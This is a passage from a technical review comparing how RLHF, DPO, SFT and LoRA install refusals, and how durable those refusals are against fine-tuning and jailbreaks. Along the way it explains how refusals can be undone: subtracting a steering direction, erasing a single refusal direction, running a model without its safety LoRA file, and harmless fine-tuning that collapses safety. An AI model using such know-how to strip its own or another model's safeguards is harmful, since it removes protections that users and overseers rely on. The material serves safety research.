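At the shared optimum, DPO can't produce shallower behavior than RLHF. The two models assign the same probability to every answer, so they respond identically to the prompts in question, even after a prefilled opening. Their safety could still differ in durability, because further training starts from the weights, and different weights can produce the same probabilities.

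### Where the equivalence fails

According to *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), RLHF and DPO share an optimum only when preference data is unlimited, optimization is exact, and the reward and policy models are flexible enough to represent the solution. Even then, the two methods approach that optimum along different paths and at different speeds. In practice, teams have a limited set of preference pairs and stop training early.

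The most serious gap for safety is probably coverage, meaning which possible answers appear in the data. Xu and colleagues built a counterexample with no prompt, three possible answers and one labeled pair, in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$.

| | $y_1$ (preferred) | $y_2$ (rejected) | $y_3$ (not in the data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimizes the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
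| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives $y_1$ probability $a$ and $y_2$ probability $b$, the DPO loss is

$$\log\big(1+(b/a)^\beta\big)$$

It reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b=0$ and $a$ is positive. The remaining probability can go to any answer, including 90% to one that nobody rated. PPO can't learn such a policy, because the KL penalty is infinite for any policy that gives probability to an answer the reference never produces.

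In safety training, $y_1$ could be a refusal, $y_2$ the harmful reply in the dataset, and $y_3$ a harmful reply in a form the dataset lacks. DPO could then eliminate the harmful reply in the dataset and make the other one more likely.

PPO's perfect protection in this example depends on the reference giving $y_3$ a probability of exactly zero, which language models almost never do for any answer. Suppose the reference instead gives $y_3$ a 1% chance and splits the rest evenly, and the reward model wrongly scores $y_3$ half a point above the refusal and $y_2$ far below both. With $\beta=0.1$, the RLHF optimum then gives $y_3$ about 75%. Xu and colleagues accept that reward models make such mistakes. They also proved that every policy PPO can reach minimizes the DPO loss too, so DPO can reach all of PPO's bad solutions and some of its own. The proof doesn't show which solution training will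 find.

They checked the idea in a small simulation with eight prompts, eight answers and preference data for only some pairs. DPO raised the probability of one answer missing from the data from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such answers unlikely. (They also ran experiments on real safety data, which belong with the other jailbreak tests.)

A poor starting model causes a different problem. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, point out that DPO rewards improvement over the reference model, which may not be enough to make the better answer the more likely one. Suppose the SFT model is 1,000 times as likely to write a harmful reply as a refusal, the refusal's reward is half a point higher, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The optimal policy multiplies the refusal's relative odds by $e^5$, or 148, which leaves the harmful reply nearly seven times as likely. By then,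 DPO's loss on that pair has fallen from 0.693 to 0.474 and the pair's weight in each update from 0.5 to 0.38, so training slows while the model still mostly complies.

Yang and colleagues treat this as a failure of the equivalence, but they acknowledge that the optimal RLHF policy also gives the harmful reply the higher probability. With unlimited data, that same policy minimizes the DPO loss. The example is a better argument for teaching refusals during SFT than for choosing PPO over DPO.

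The last condition, flexibility, is relevant to LoRA. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example in which DPO fails even with unlimited data and exact optimization, because the policy has too little capacity to represent the optimum. DPO can then learn the intended preference or its opposite, depending on how often each pair appears in the data. LoRA narrows the set of policies that training can reach, so combining it with DPO carries this risk in principle. Only experiments can show whether rank 16 or 32 is restrictive enough to matter in a model with billions of parameters.

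### On-policy training changes a model less

All of these arguments favor PPO or favor neither method. Research on forgetting suggests that training a model on its own answers tends to leave it closer to where it started, but it is harder to say which method this favors.

For example, suppose a model complies with a request 60% of the time, gives a short refusal 30% of the time and a long refusal 10%. Online reinforcement learning samples these answers and reinforces both kinds of refusal, so the model tends toward 75% short refusals and 25% long ones. SFT on a dataset of long refusals pushes the model toward 100% long refusals. Neither model complies anymore, but the first has a KL divergence of 0.92 from the original and the second has 2.30.

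*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that online reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the successful policy closest to the starting one. The proof assumes that any blend of two available policies is also available, which is not generally true of a neural network with a fixed set of weights.

"RL's Razor" tested the idea by training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with either SFT or GRPO. GRPO had no KL penalty, so nothing explicitly kept the model close to the original. Across dozens of runs with different settings, the paper compared each method's gains on the new tasks with its losses on six unrelated benchmarks. GRPO improved on the new tasks with almost no loss elsewhere, while SFT reached similar scores only by losing older abilities.

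The KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image-classification task and 71% in the language models. In the toy task, the researchers could also calculate which correct labels would keep this divergence smallest. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the benefit came from the training data and not from the algorithm as such.

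One of their comparisons included SimPO, an offline preference method with a loss similar to DPO's but no reference model. Training with SimPO on correct and incorrect answers from other sources caused about as much forgetting as SFT, while a simple on-policy method that reinforced only correct answers did about as well as GRPO. DPO may behave like SimPO, although its reference model could restrain it somewhat.

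*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model on one of three tasks and measured its average drop in accuracy across the other two, a mathematics benchmark and two safety datasets. The table shows the larger models' gain on the trained task and average drop elsewhere, both in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

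| Model | Trained task | SFT: gain | SFT: drop | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
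| Qwen 2.5 7B | Arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Chen and colleagues then looked for the cause of the low forgetting. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions. Replacing GRPO with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't compare answers within a group, reduced the gains, but forgetting stayed low. That left on-policy data as the main explanation. SFT on answers the model wrote before training still caused a lot of forgetting, but SFT on answers it rewrote at the start of each pass through the data caused little or none. Rewriting the answers each pass is a much cheaper way to get most of the benefit for a team that can't afford PPO.

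They are less convinced that KL divergence fully explains forgetting. In their experiments its correlation with forgetting was only 0.52, and sometimes the model with the higher divergence forgot less. In a simulation, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the target behavior was far from anything the model already did.

### A small change may leave harmful abilities in place

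Both studies start with a finished chat model and train it on something new, so they apply most directly to later fine-tuning. They suggest that a model will lose less of its safety if a customer adapts it with on-policy training rather than SFT. Chen and colleagues average the safety datasets with other tasks, so their headline numbers don't show how much safety alone declined.

When safety is the new behavior, on-policy training's preservation of old abilities becomes a drawback, because those abilities include writing harmful answers. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning suppresses harmful abilities without removing them, as Gong and colleagues argued about safety alignment generally. If so, full RLHF might install refusals that do little damage to other abilities but are easy to undo.

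The formula for the optimum complicates this argument. Suppose that, after a compliant opening, the reference model has a 0.1% chance of stopping and refusing, and that the reward model scores this recovery one point above continuing to comply. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy recovers 96% of the time. So the RLHF objective doesn't itself favor shallow safety, at least if the reward model scores recoveries higher. The obstacle is the sampling problem that Qi and colleagues described. Once the policy reliably refuses, PPO has almost no compliant openings to train on, whereas an offline dataset can deliberately include such recoveries.

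All these methods may also share a cause of shallow safety. Language models tend to continue a refusal once they have begun one, and *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) uses this tendency to derive that the later words of an answer produce only small gradients, whatever the alignment objective. On this account, DPO and PPO should both produce refusals that fail under prefilling, unless the training data is designed to target later positions.

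Theory doesn't yet show whether on-policy training makes installed safety more or less durable. Neither Shenfeld and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues trained models to refuse and then tried to undo the training. A small KL divergence from the original model also doesn't mean that only a few updates separate the two models, because KL compares their outputs rather than their weights.

### What a rank limit restricts

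The rank of a weight change measures its number of independent directions, not its size, so LoRA's low rank does not imply that the safety it installs is superficial. With LoRA at rank $r$, the change to a layer's output always lies within an $r$-dimensional space, and inputs with no component along a certain $r$ directions produce no change. Within those directions, the change can be as large as training makes it. Multiplying the update $BA$ by 100 makes it 100 times larger but leaves its rank the same.

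A low-rank change can still have a large effect on behavior. Erasing one direction from a layer's output is a rank-one change. If refusals depend on a single direction, as in the OLMo 2 model that Labunets studied, a change of very low rank could in principle create or remove most of them. Later layers also process the altered layer's output, so a narrow change early in the network can spread.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that neither the rank nor the size of a weight update predicted forgetting well. SFT caused much more forgetting than reinforcement learning, though both made full-rank changes to the weights. In the toy task, three measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 96% for KL divergence. They measured the loss of old abilities, not the strength of new refusals, but their results give little reason to judge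 an update by its rank.

### Safety in a few sharply curved directions

A rank limit would matter more if safety itself occupied only a few directions among a model's weights. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, start from that premise to explain why harmless fine-tuning damages refusals. They measure safety as the average log-probability of ideal safe answers. For a small change in the weights, $\Delta\theta$, the loss of safety is approximately

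$$\Delta u\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a small step in each direction changes the model's answers. In directions of high curvature, even a short step does a lot of damage.

If only a few directions have high curvature, harmless training ought to miss them. In a model with 7 billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, a random update would put about one seven-millionth of its squared length into those directions. Yet harmless training does weaken refusals, so Springer and colleagues looked at how the path of training bends. After time $t$, the weights have moved by

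$$\theta(t)-\theta^*=-t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g+O(t^3)$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the safe starting model, $g$ is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at that point, and $\nabla g$ describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The term $O(t^3)$ is an error that shrinks like $t^3$.

Their theorem assumes that safety depends on a few directions with high curvature, that the initial gradient $g$ nearly avoids them, and that the bending term $(\nabla g)g$ points partly into them, with a strength of at least $\gamma$ once weighted by the curvature. The weighted movement into those directions then grows like $\gamma t^2/2$. Because the damage is half the square of that movement, it grows like $\gamma^2t^4/8$, and doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. This would explain why safety can look stable at first and then collapse, and why a defense that checks only the initial gradient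 doesn't help for long.

The proof does not fully establish this fourth-power law. Its lower bound subtracts an error term of order $t^3$ from the growing damage. Early in training, when $t$ is small, $t^3$ is larger than $t^4$, so the bound can be negative, in which case it guarantees nothing. The proof also assumes that the starting model is perfectly safe, although an appendix replaces this with a weaker assumption about the shape of the loss. Springer and colleagues did not measure the bending term, because computing it for a large model takes too much compute.

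Their experiments support other parts of the theory. Using 100 safe answers, they found that a few directions accounted for most of the curvature. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and calculated how far each update moved into these sensitive directions. When all the weights were trained, this overlap was generally larger for the datasets that did more harm. With LoRA at rank 64, the overlap did not clearly track harm, so the theory is weakest for the method that small teams use most. Even a clear match would show only that movement in these directions accompanies harm, not that curvature caused the movement. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) later found that alignment training made the safety curvature flatter, which conflicts with the theory's premise.

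The theorem applies equally to refusals trained with PPO, DPO or LoRA, because it doesn't depend on how the model learned them. It would predict more fragile safety from a cheaper method only if that method left sharper curvature or a stronger bending term. Springer and colleagues compared LoRA with full training for fine-tuning a finished model, not for the original safety training.

### Elasticity and the pull of pretraining

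*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces fragility to the amount of data behind each behavior. It treats a language model as a data compressor, since predicting text and compressing it are mathematically the same task. In its analysis, the language model learns from a huge pretraining set, a much smaller alignment set and a tiny set of new data. As the new data grows, the model's fit to the alignment set worsens faster than its fit to the pretraining set, by a factor proportional to the size of the pretraining set divided by the size of the alignment set. If pretraining used a trillion tokens and alignment used 10 million, that ratio is 100,000.

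Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, with alignment as the weak spring. The same force stretches the weak spring much more than the stiff one. They call the resulting tendency to return to pretrained behavior "elasticity."

In one test, they saved models at successive points during SFT and trained each to imitate another. Training a later model to imitate an earlier one gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though the difference was sometimes tiny (0.2320 against 0.2327 in one case). In another test, they trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer but lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

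In the experiments, safety fell faster in models trained on more safe examples, which doesn't fit the spring analogy well. Under that analogy, a larger alignment set should act as a stiffer spring and give way more slowly, which would favor well-funded developers with more safety data. Ji and colleagues explain that models trained on more safe examples have moved further from their pretrained behavior and so rebound harder. If that is right, methods that move the model less, such as on-policy training, might lead to a weaker rebound, but this is an extrapolation they did not test.

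The theorem also relies on strong simplifications. It assumes that all the datasets follow the same heavy-tailed distribution, which Ji and colleagues list as their main theoretical limitation. It also describes a model fitted to all the data at once, whereas developers train in stages and the latest data can have an outsized effect.

Elasticity gives no direct reason to expect DPO or LoRA to be more fragile than PPO. The theorem depends only on the amount of data, and any alignment dataset is tiny compared with the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues used SFT to install the initial behavior and DPO only to reverse it, so they have no evidence on whether behavior learned through PPO would rebound more slowly.

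## What the methods change inside the network

Models that give the same answers can still differ in how durable their refusals are, so researchers have compared the internals of models before and after safety training. Most of this work covers SFT, DPO and LoRA, and very little covers PPO.

### How researchers trace a change

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, or vector, and updates it layer by layer. In every layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of thousands of artificial neurons, processes each token separately. Both add their results to the token's vector. Activations are the values these parts produce. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary, and the tokens that match best are the most likely to come next.

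Activation patching tests which parts of a network cause a behavior. Researchers copy one part's activations from one run into another, or from a trained model into its untrained version, and measure how much the output changes.

A steering vector is a fixed vector that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs. They often compute it as the difference between the average activations for two sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless ones. Adding the vector strengthens a behavior, and subtracting it weakens the behavior.

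Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into simple pieces:

$$W=\sigma_1u_1v_1^{\top}+\sigma_2u_2v_2^{\top}+\dots$$

Each piece takes the input's component along the input direction $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and adds the result to the output along the output direction $u_i$. The pieces run from the largest singular value to the smallest. If the first singular value is far larger than the rest, the matrix is close to rank one.

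### Early work on DPO

Lee and colleagues (2024) studied how DPO makes GPT-2 Medium, a small older model, write less toxic text. They concluded that DPO makes the neurons that promote toxic words less active, so that the model bypasses them, but doesn't delete them. On this account, the model keeps its capacity for toxic text, and that capacity could be reactivated.

Later work found that these neurons explain only part of the effect. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* attributed 31.8% of the toxicity reduction to deactivated toxic neurons. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) found an even smaller share. In each of four models, they set the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity to their post-DPO activations. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B and about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

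The rest of the effect came from small shifts spread over all the MLP neurons. About half the neurons moved toward less toxicity and the other half toward more, with a net reduction. The shifts were so slight that Yang and colleagues could imitate them without training, by adjusting the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each. Toxicity fell at least as far as it had with DPO, though text quality dropped slightly.

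They suggest that DPO only thinly masks harmful abilities, so a small disturbance anywhere in the network could bring those abilities back. They didn't attack or retrain the models to test this. The same result could support the opposite guess, since a change spread over every neuron leaves no small group for an attacker to disable. They leave SFT and RLHF to future work.

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) compared SFT, DPO and unlearning. Unlearning trains the model toward the safe answer and directly away from the harmful one. The researchers trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each input pairs an operation with something to apply it to. Neither part is unsafe alone, but some combinations are, just as "design" and "bomb" are harmless words that together make a harmful request. The models learned to answer unsafe combinations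 with a special token that stood for a refusal.

SFT, DPO and unlearning all made small changes to the MLP weights that acted mainly on unsafe inputs. The changes added outputs in directions that the original weights barely used, which moved the activations of unsafe inputs into a separate cluster. DPO and unlearning pulled the safe and unsafe clusters further apart than SFT did, and their models were harder to attack. Successful jailbreaks had activations close to those of safe inputs, so the weight changes had little effect on them.

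The methods seem to have differed more in degree than in kind. When the researchers pushed the SFT model's weights further in the direction that training had moved them, the model became more robust to jailbreaks and still handled safe inputs well. The experiment used an artificial language with a one-token refusal, which is far simpler than what a chat model handles, but it gives no sign that DPO is shallower than SFT.

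### The case that DPO only steers

*D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim about shallowness. It argues that DPO does little more than add a steering vector to the model's activations, and so changes how a model behaves but not what it "believes". It supports this with a derivation, an experiment and a spectral analysis.

The derivation treats each answer as a single token. If $h$ is the vector after the last layer and $e_y$ is the stored vector for token $y$, then

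$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=h\cdot e_y-\log\sum_{y'}e^{\,h\cdot e_{y'}}$$

The sum is the same for the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$, so it cancels when one subtracts their log-probabilities:

$$\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)=h\cdot v,\qquad v=e_{y_w}-e_{y_l}$$

The DPO loss depends on $h$ only through $h\cdot v$, so its gradient is

$$\nabla_h\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,(1-p)\,v$$

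Here $p$ is the probability that the model, used as its own reward model, assigns to the correct ranking. Each training step pushes $h$ along $v$. If many preference pairs have similar vectors $v$, the pushes add up to a shift in one dominant direction.

Real answers have many tokens, and once two answers diverge, the model is in a different state for each, so the sums no longer cancel. More importantly, the derivation isn't specific to DPO. The gradient of one token's log-probability is $e_y-\bar e$, where $\bar e$ is the average of all the stored vectors, weighted by the model's probabilities. SFT pushes $h$ along this vector, and so does PPO, by an amount that depends on how much better the answer did than the critic predicted. DPO's $v$ is the difference between two such vectors. So the derivation gives no reason to think that DPO steers and PPO doesn't.

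Raina and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on two public preference datasets. They recorded how training changed the final-layer vector for each held-out prompt and averaged these changes into a single vector, $v^\star$. Most of the changes pointed nearly the same way as the average, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.96 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Adding $v^\star$ to the original model's activations improved its alignment scores and lowered toxicity, but past a certain strength its answers began to drift off topic. Subtracting $v^\star$ from the DPO model's activations weakened the training's effect, and subtracting it at full strength made the model behave almost as it had before DPO.

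The subtraction result follows partly from arithmetic. Since $v^\star$ is the average of "DPO minus original", subtracting it from a typical DPO vector gives back roughly the original vector and output. This would work for any training method that shifted every prompt's vector in about the same way.

The spectral analysis also partly repeats the experiment's result. The researchers put the changes for all prompts into one matrix and found that its second singular value was usually less than a tenth of the first. Any matrix whose columns all point in similar directions will have a second singular value much smaller than its first. The description "nearly rank one" also leaves out part of each change. With cosines between 0.92 and 0.96, about 8% to 15% of the squared length of a typical change points in other directions. That part could be noise, or it could contain whatever is specific to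 a prompt.

Findings also differ on where the change happens. Raina and colleagues found the collapse toward one direction in the upper layers, from about layer 22 of 32. In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) patched activations from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct into its base model and found the strongest effect in the middle layers, around layer 8 of 16, where four directions reproduced nearly all of that effect. The test used only 80 preference pairs, and it doesn't isolate DPO because it used a finished chat model.

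### Does low rank mean "not internalized"?

Suppose the steering account is right. Raina and colleagues write the change for a prompt $x$ as

$$\Delta h(x)\approx\alpha(x)\,v^\star$$

The direction is the same for every prompt, but the amount $\alpha(x)$ can vary. In a model that refuses well, $\alpha(x)$ would be large for a question about building a bomb and close to zero for one about repairing a bicycle. To compute $\alpha(x)$, the model has to recognize harm, which it could do crudely, by reacting to certain words, or well, by working out what the request would lead to. The change has rank one either way. Refusing or complying is close to a yes-or-no decision, so one direction may be enough to represent it.

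To tell the two apart, researchers would have to measure how $\alpha(x)$ changes with rewordings, unfamiliar topics and harmless requests that sound dangerous. *D-STEER* doesn't report these measurements. The near-uniform shift it found across prompts may partly reflect a general change in tone, since much of the training data concerns helpfulness rather than refusal.

Cao and colleagues found that probes can still detect harmful requests after refusals have weakened, which also suggests that recognizing harm and acting on it are separate steps. A fragile connection between them could be a weakness even if the model recognizes harm well. If one direction carries the decision to refuse, someone with access to the weights can remove it, as in the OLMo 2 model that Labunets studied. That weakness is separate from failing against jailbreak prompts or after harmless fine-tuning.

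### The missing measurements of PPO

Raina and colleagues did not run the same tests on an SFT or PPO model, so their results can show that DPO may be shallow but not that it is shallower than full RLHF.

Other measurements suggest that online reinforcement learning also makes narrow changes. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) applied SVD to the weight changes from reinforcement learning, kept only the first component of each, and scaled it up to the size of the full change. It calls the result "rank-1 dominance". According to *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), the stripped-down models reasoned almost as well as the fully trained ones, and adding more components made little difference. Those experiments measured reasoning and not refusals, but they suggest that a narrow weight change can reflect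 real mathematical ability rather than an imitation of it.

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) measured the share of weights that stayed essentially the same during training in released models. The share was 76% and 88% in two DPO models, 50% and 73% in two ORPO models, 68% in one GRPO model, and 52% and 75% in two PPO models. The DPO models had the highest shares, though one PPO model was within a point of the lower DPO figure. There are only one or two models per method, and they also differ in size, data and length of training, so we can't attribute the differences in share to the method.

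A more direct comparison did find that DPO changed the weights more consistently than PPO. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B with each method using three random seeds, once to favor helpful answers and once to favor unhelpful ones. The weight changes from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.998 for DPO, while for PPO it was 0.925 in the helpful runs and 0.874 in the unhelpful ones. Subtracting the unhelpful change from the helpful one to isolate helpfulness left the similarity at 0.999 for DPO but lowered it to 0.257 for PPO, so most of what the PPO runs had in common was unrelated to the preference.

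They suspect that noise in the reward is responsible. PPO's on-policy data also differ from run to run. So the two methods do change the weights differently, but consistency between seeds doesn't show that safety is deeper. If anything, the result is a reason not to treat a single PPO model as typical.

Of the studies of safety mechanisms, the one by Jain and colleagues comes closest to including full RLHF. They repeated parts of their analysis on Llama-2-7B-chat, whose training ended with PPO, and on the 8B chat version of Llama 3. Harmful and harmless requests formed separate clusters in both. They compared each finished chat model with its base model, so the results can't isolate the effect of any one training stage. Still, the pattern they found with cheaper safety training also appears in a model that went through full RLHF.

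### Three offline methods in three base models

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, provide the most careful comparison of where refusals are located in a network. They trained all the weights of the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways, with SFT, with ORPO, and with SFT on answers that first reason about whether the request is harmful. They left out online reinforcement learning because it generates its own data, which would have made the comparison less even.

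They then took 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. For each component in the most influential layers, they replaced its activation on the harmful prompt with its activation on the matching harmless one. A score of 1 means this swap alone brings the model's tendency to refuse to its level on the harmless prompt. A negative score means the component's original activation reduced that tendency.

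| Base model | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | one attention head stands out, against refusal (−0.33) | one MLP dominates (+0.90) | spread across MLPs |
| Gemma-2-9B | nearly even across components (+0.24 to +0.47) | uneven, with MLPs at −0.44 and +0.25 | nearly even, in the same range as SFT |
| Qwen3-8B | MLPs in the top layers support refusal | MLPs matter most, one of them against refusal (−0.36) | MLPs matter most (up to +0.48), heads less (up to +0.19) |

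ORPO, the cheap preference method, did not concentrate refusals more than SFT did. It spread them out more in Llama, and the two methods looked alike in Gemma. Models trained with ORPO also had the lowest jailbreak success rates in nearly every comparison. The base model mattered about as much as the training method, since SFT produced a different pattern in each of the three base models.

Training on reasoning differed more consistently from the other two methods. In all three base models, the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts was more similar between SFT and ORPO than between either of them and the reasoning version. In Llama and Qwen, this separation peaked in the later-middle layers after SFT and ORPO, but rose gradually through the network after training on reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues describe this gradual rise as more distributed. Their patching results complicate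 that description, because a signal that builds up over many layers can still depend on one component near the end, and a single MLP had a score of 0.90 in the Llama model trained on reasoning.

Based on these results and some steering experiments, the researchers propose a three-way trade-off. They think safe alignment should spread refusals over many components, preserve general ability when someone steers the model toward safety, and allow small, local corrections. None of the three methods achieved all of this.

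The trade-off is less firmly established than the measurements. Spreading refusal across many components makes it hard to correct locally almost by definition, because editing one component has little effect if none matters much. Whether steering damages general ability seems to depend mainly on the base model. Steering Llama toward refusal cut its accuracy on a set of knowledge questions from around 30% to between 0% and 4%, whichever of the three training methods was used, while the Gemma models kept their accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues count it as a failure to keep safety and ability apart that Gemma trained with ORPO refused 31.6% of harmless but alarming prompts, although Gemma trained with SFT refused 36% of them.

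Two other problems make differences between the methods uncertain. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so its training set was different, with 11,179 prompts from a safety dataset. The SFT models were trained on 4,000 prompts from that dataset and 16,000 ordinary instructions. The measurements are also somewhat noisy. Between two runs of the same Gemma ORPO model, 18 of the 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance. When the researchers resampled the prompts, the ranking of components in the Gemma SFT and ORPO models was not very stable.

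### What LoRA adds to a weight matrix

LoRA raises a different question, because it restricts the weight changes themselves. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared models that had learned the same tasks with LoRA and with full training. They decomposed each weight matrix before and after, and looked for strong output directions in the trained matrix that resembled none of the original ones. They call such a direction an intruder dimension. Formally, a direction $y_j$ of the trained matrix is an intruder if its cosine similarity with every original direction $x_i$ stays below a threshold $\epsilon$:

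$$\max_i\,\cos(y_j,x_i)<\epsilon$$

LoRA produced many intruders among the ten strongest directions of each matrix. Full training produced almost none, because it mostly adjusted existing directions slightly. Intruders became rarer at high ranks, and a Llama 2 model trained on mathematics with LoRA at rank 2048 had none.

Models with more intruders showed more forgetting, meaning they lost more of the abilities they had from pretraining. To test whether the intruders caused the forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues took a Llama 2 7B model trained on mathematics and shrank the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size. This undid a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. Shrinking original directions of similar strength made the forgetting worse.

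LoRA still forgot less than full training when a model learned a single task, provided the learning rate was not too high. The researchers expected this advantage to disappear over a sequence of tasks, because every new task adds more intruders. They trained RoBERTa-base, a small model for classifying text, on six tasks in a row and merged each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next. The LoRA models lost their earlier skills faster than the fully trained ones, and those with the lowest ranks lost them fastest.

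This might suggest that refusals learned with LoRA will be lost sooner, but none of the tasks involved safety. The LoRA models also used LoRA for both the earlier and later tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the skills they learned first were more fragile or the later training was more destructive.

### Safety updates that avoid the model's main directions

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* applied a related analysis to refusals. The researchers trained released chat models to refuse jailbreak prompts, using SFT and DPO, through LoRA and with all the weights. They decomposed the original weights $W_0$ and the weight change $\Delta W$ and compared the eight strongest input directions of each, the columns of $V_0$ and $V_\Delta$. The entries of

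$$V_\Delta^{\top}V_0$$

are the cosines between the two sets of directions. The largest entry was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full training. In other words, LoRA's safety update responds mostly to parts of the input that the original matrix makes little use of. LoRA updates for finance and programming overlapped more with the original directions.

The activation changes are consistent with this. LoRA changed the weights more than full training did in most layers, but LoRA with SFT moved the activations less on harmless prompts and more on jailbreak prompts, as a safety update should. General abilities declined little, and jailbreak success fell sharply with SFT, though less with DPO.

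The word "orthogonal" somewhat overstates the overlap result. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.016, so a low overlap with the original matrix's top eight directions is close to chance. The high overlap for full training is more informative. The original matrix also has thousands of other directions, which together with the top eight usually cover nearly the whole space, so no update can avoid them all.

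Shuttleworth and colleagues treat unfamiliar directions as a cause of forgetting, while here unfamiliar directions explain why the model forgets so little. Both can be true, because intruder dimensions concern a matrix's output, while this overlap concerns the inputs its update responds to. An update can write strongly in a new direction and still do little harm if ordinary text rarely activates the update.

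### A clean addition or a removable patch

An update that avoids the model's main directions could be either more durable or easier to remove, depending on what comes next. Training on one example changes a weight matrix by a multiple of $g\,h^{\top}$, where $h$ is the input to that matrix and $g$ shows how its output should change. The effect of this change on a safety direction $v$ is

$$(g\,h^{\top})\,v=g\,(h\cdot v)$$

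If harmless text never points along $v$, then $h\cdot v=0$ and benign fine-tuning doesn't change the matrix's response to $v$, so it wouldn't weaken the refusals. But real inputs are never perfectly orthogonal to $v$, and training also changes the layers below, which can turn $h$ toward $v over time. Springer and colleagues describe a similar drift into sensitive directions in their theory.

Harmful fine-tuning is different because harmful requests do point along $v$, so their gradients act directly on the safety update. Because those directions do little else, reversing the update barely affects the model's performance on other tasks. The same separation that protects refusals from harmless data would then also make them easy for an attacker to remove. When a developer distributes the LoRA matrices as a separate file, anyone can run the model without them.

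Full training mixes safety with the model's other abilities. Later training on harmless data could therefore disturb refusals more than it would after LoRA, but an attacker who removed the refusals might also damage those abilities. The LoRA researchers tested neither possibility. Their later rounds of training only added more safety data, and they left PPO and GRPO to future work.

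## Controlled tests against jailbreak prompts

Measurements of a model's internals can suggest that a cheaper alignment method produces weak refusals, but only an attack can confirm it. The simplest attacks use only prompts, and researchers test them on copies of one model trained in different ways.

### LoRA against full training

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, which supplied the overlap measurements for LoRA, also tested how well models resist jailbreaks after LoRA and after full training, which updates all the weights. The researchers trained three released chat models on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts of 15 types, using SFT and DPO, each with both methods. In some full-training runs, they also added 12,000 ordinary examples to keep the models from losing other abilities.

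They then attacked the models with prompts from other collections, including WildJailbreak, a large set of synthetic jailbreaks based on real chatbot conversations. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on WildJailbreak for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, along with their scores out of 100 on MMLU (a multiple-choice knowledge test) and competition mathematics.

| Safety training | Qwen: ASR | Qwen: MMLU | Qwen: math | Llama: ASR | Llama: MMLU | Llama: math |
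|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
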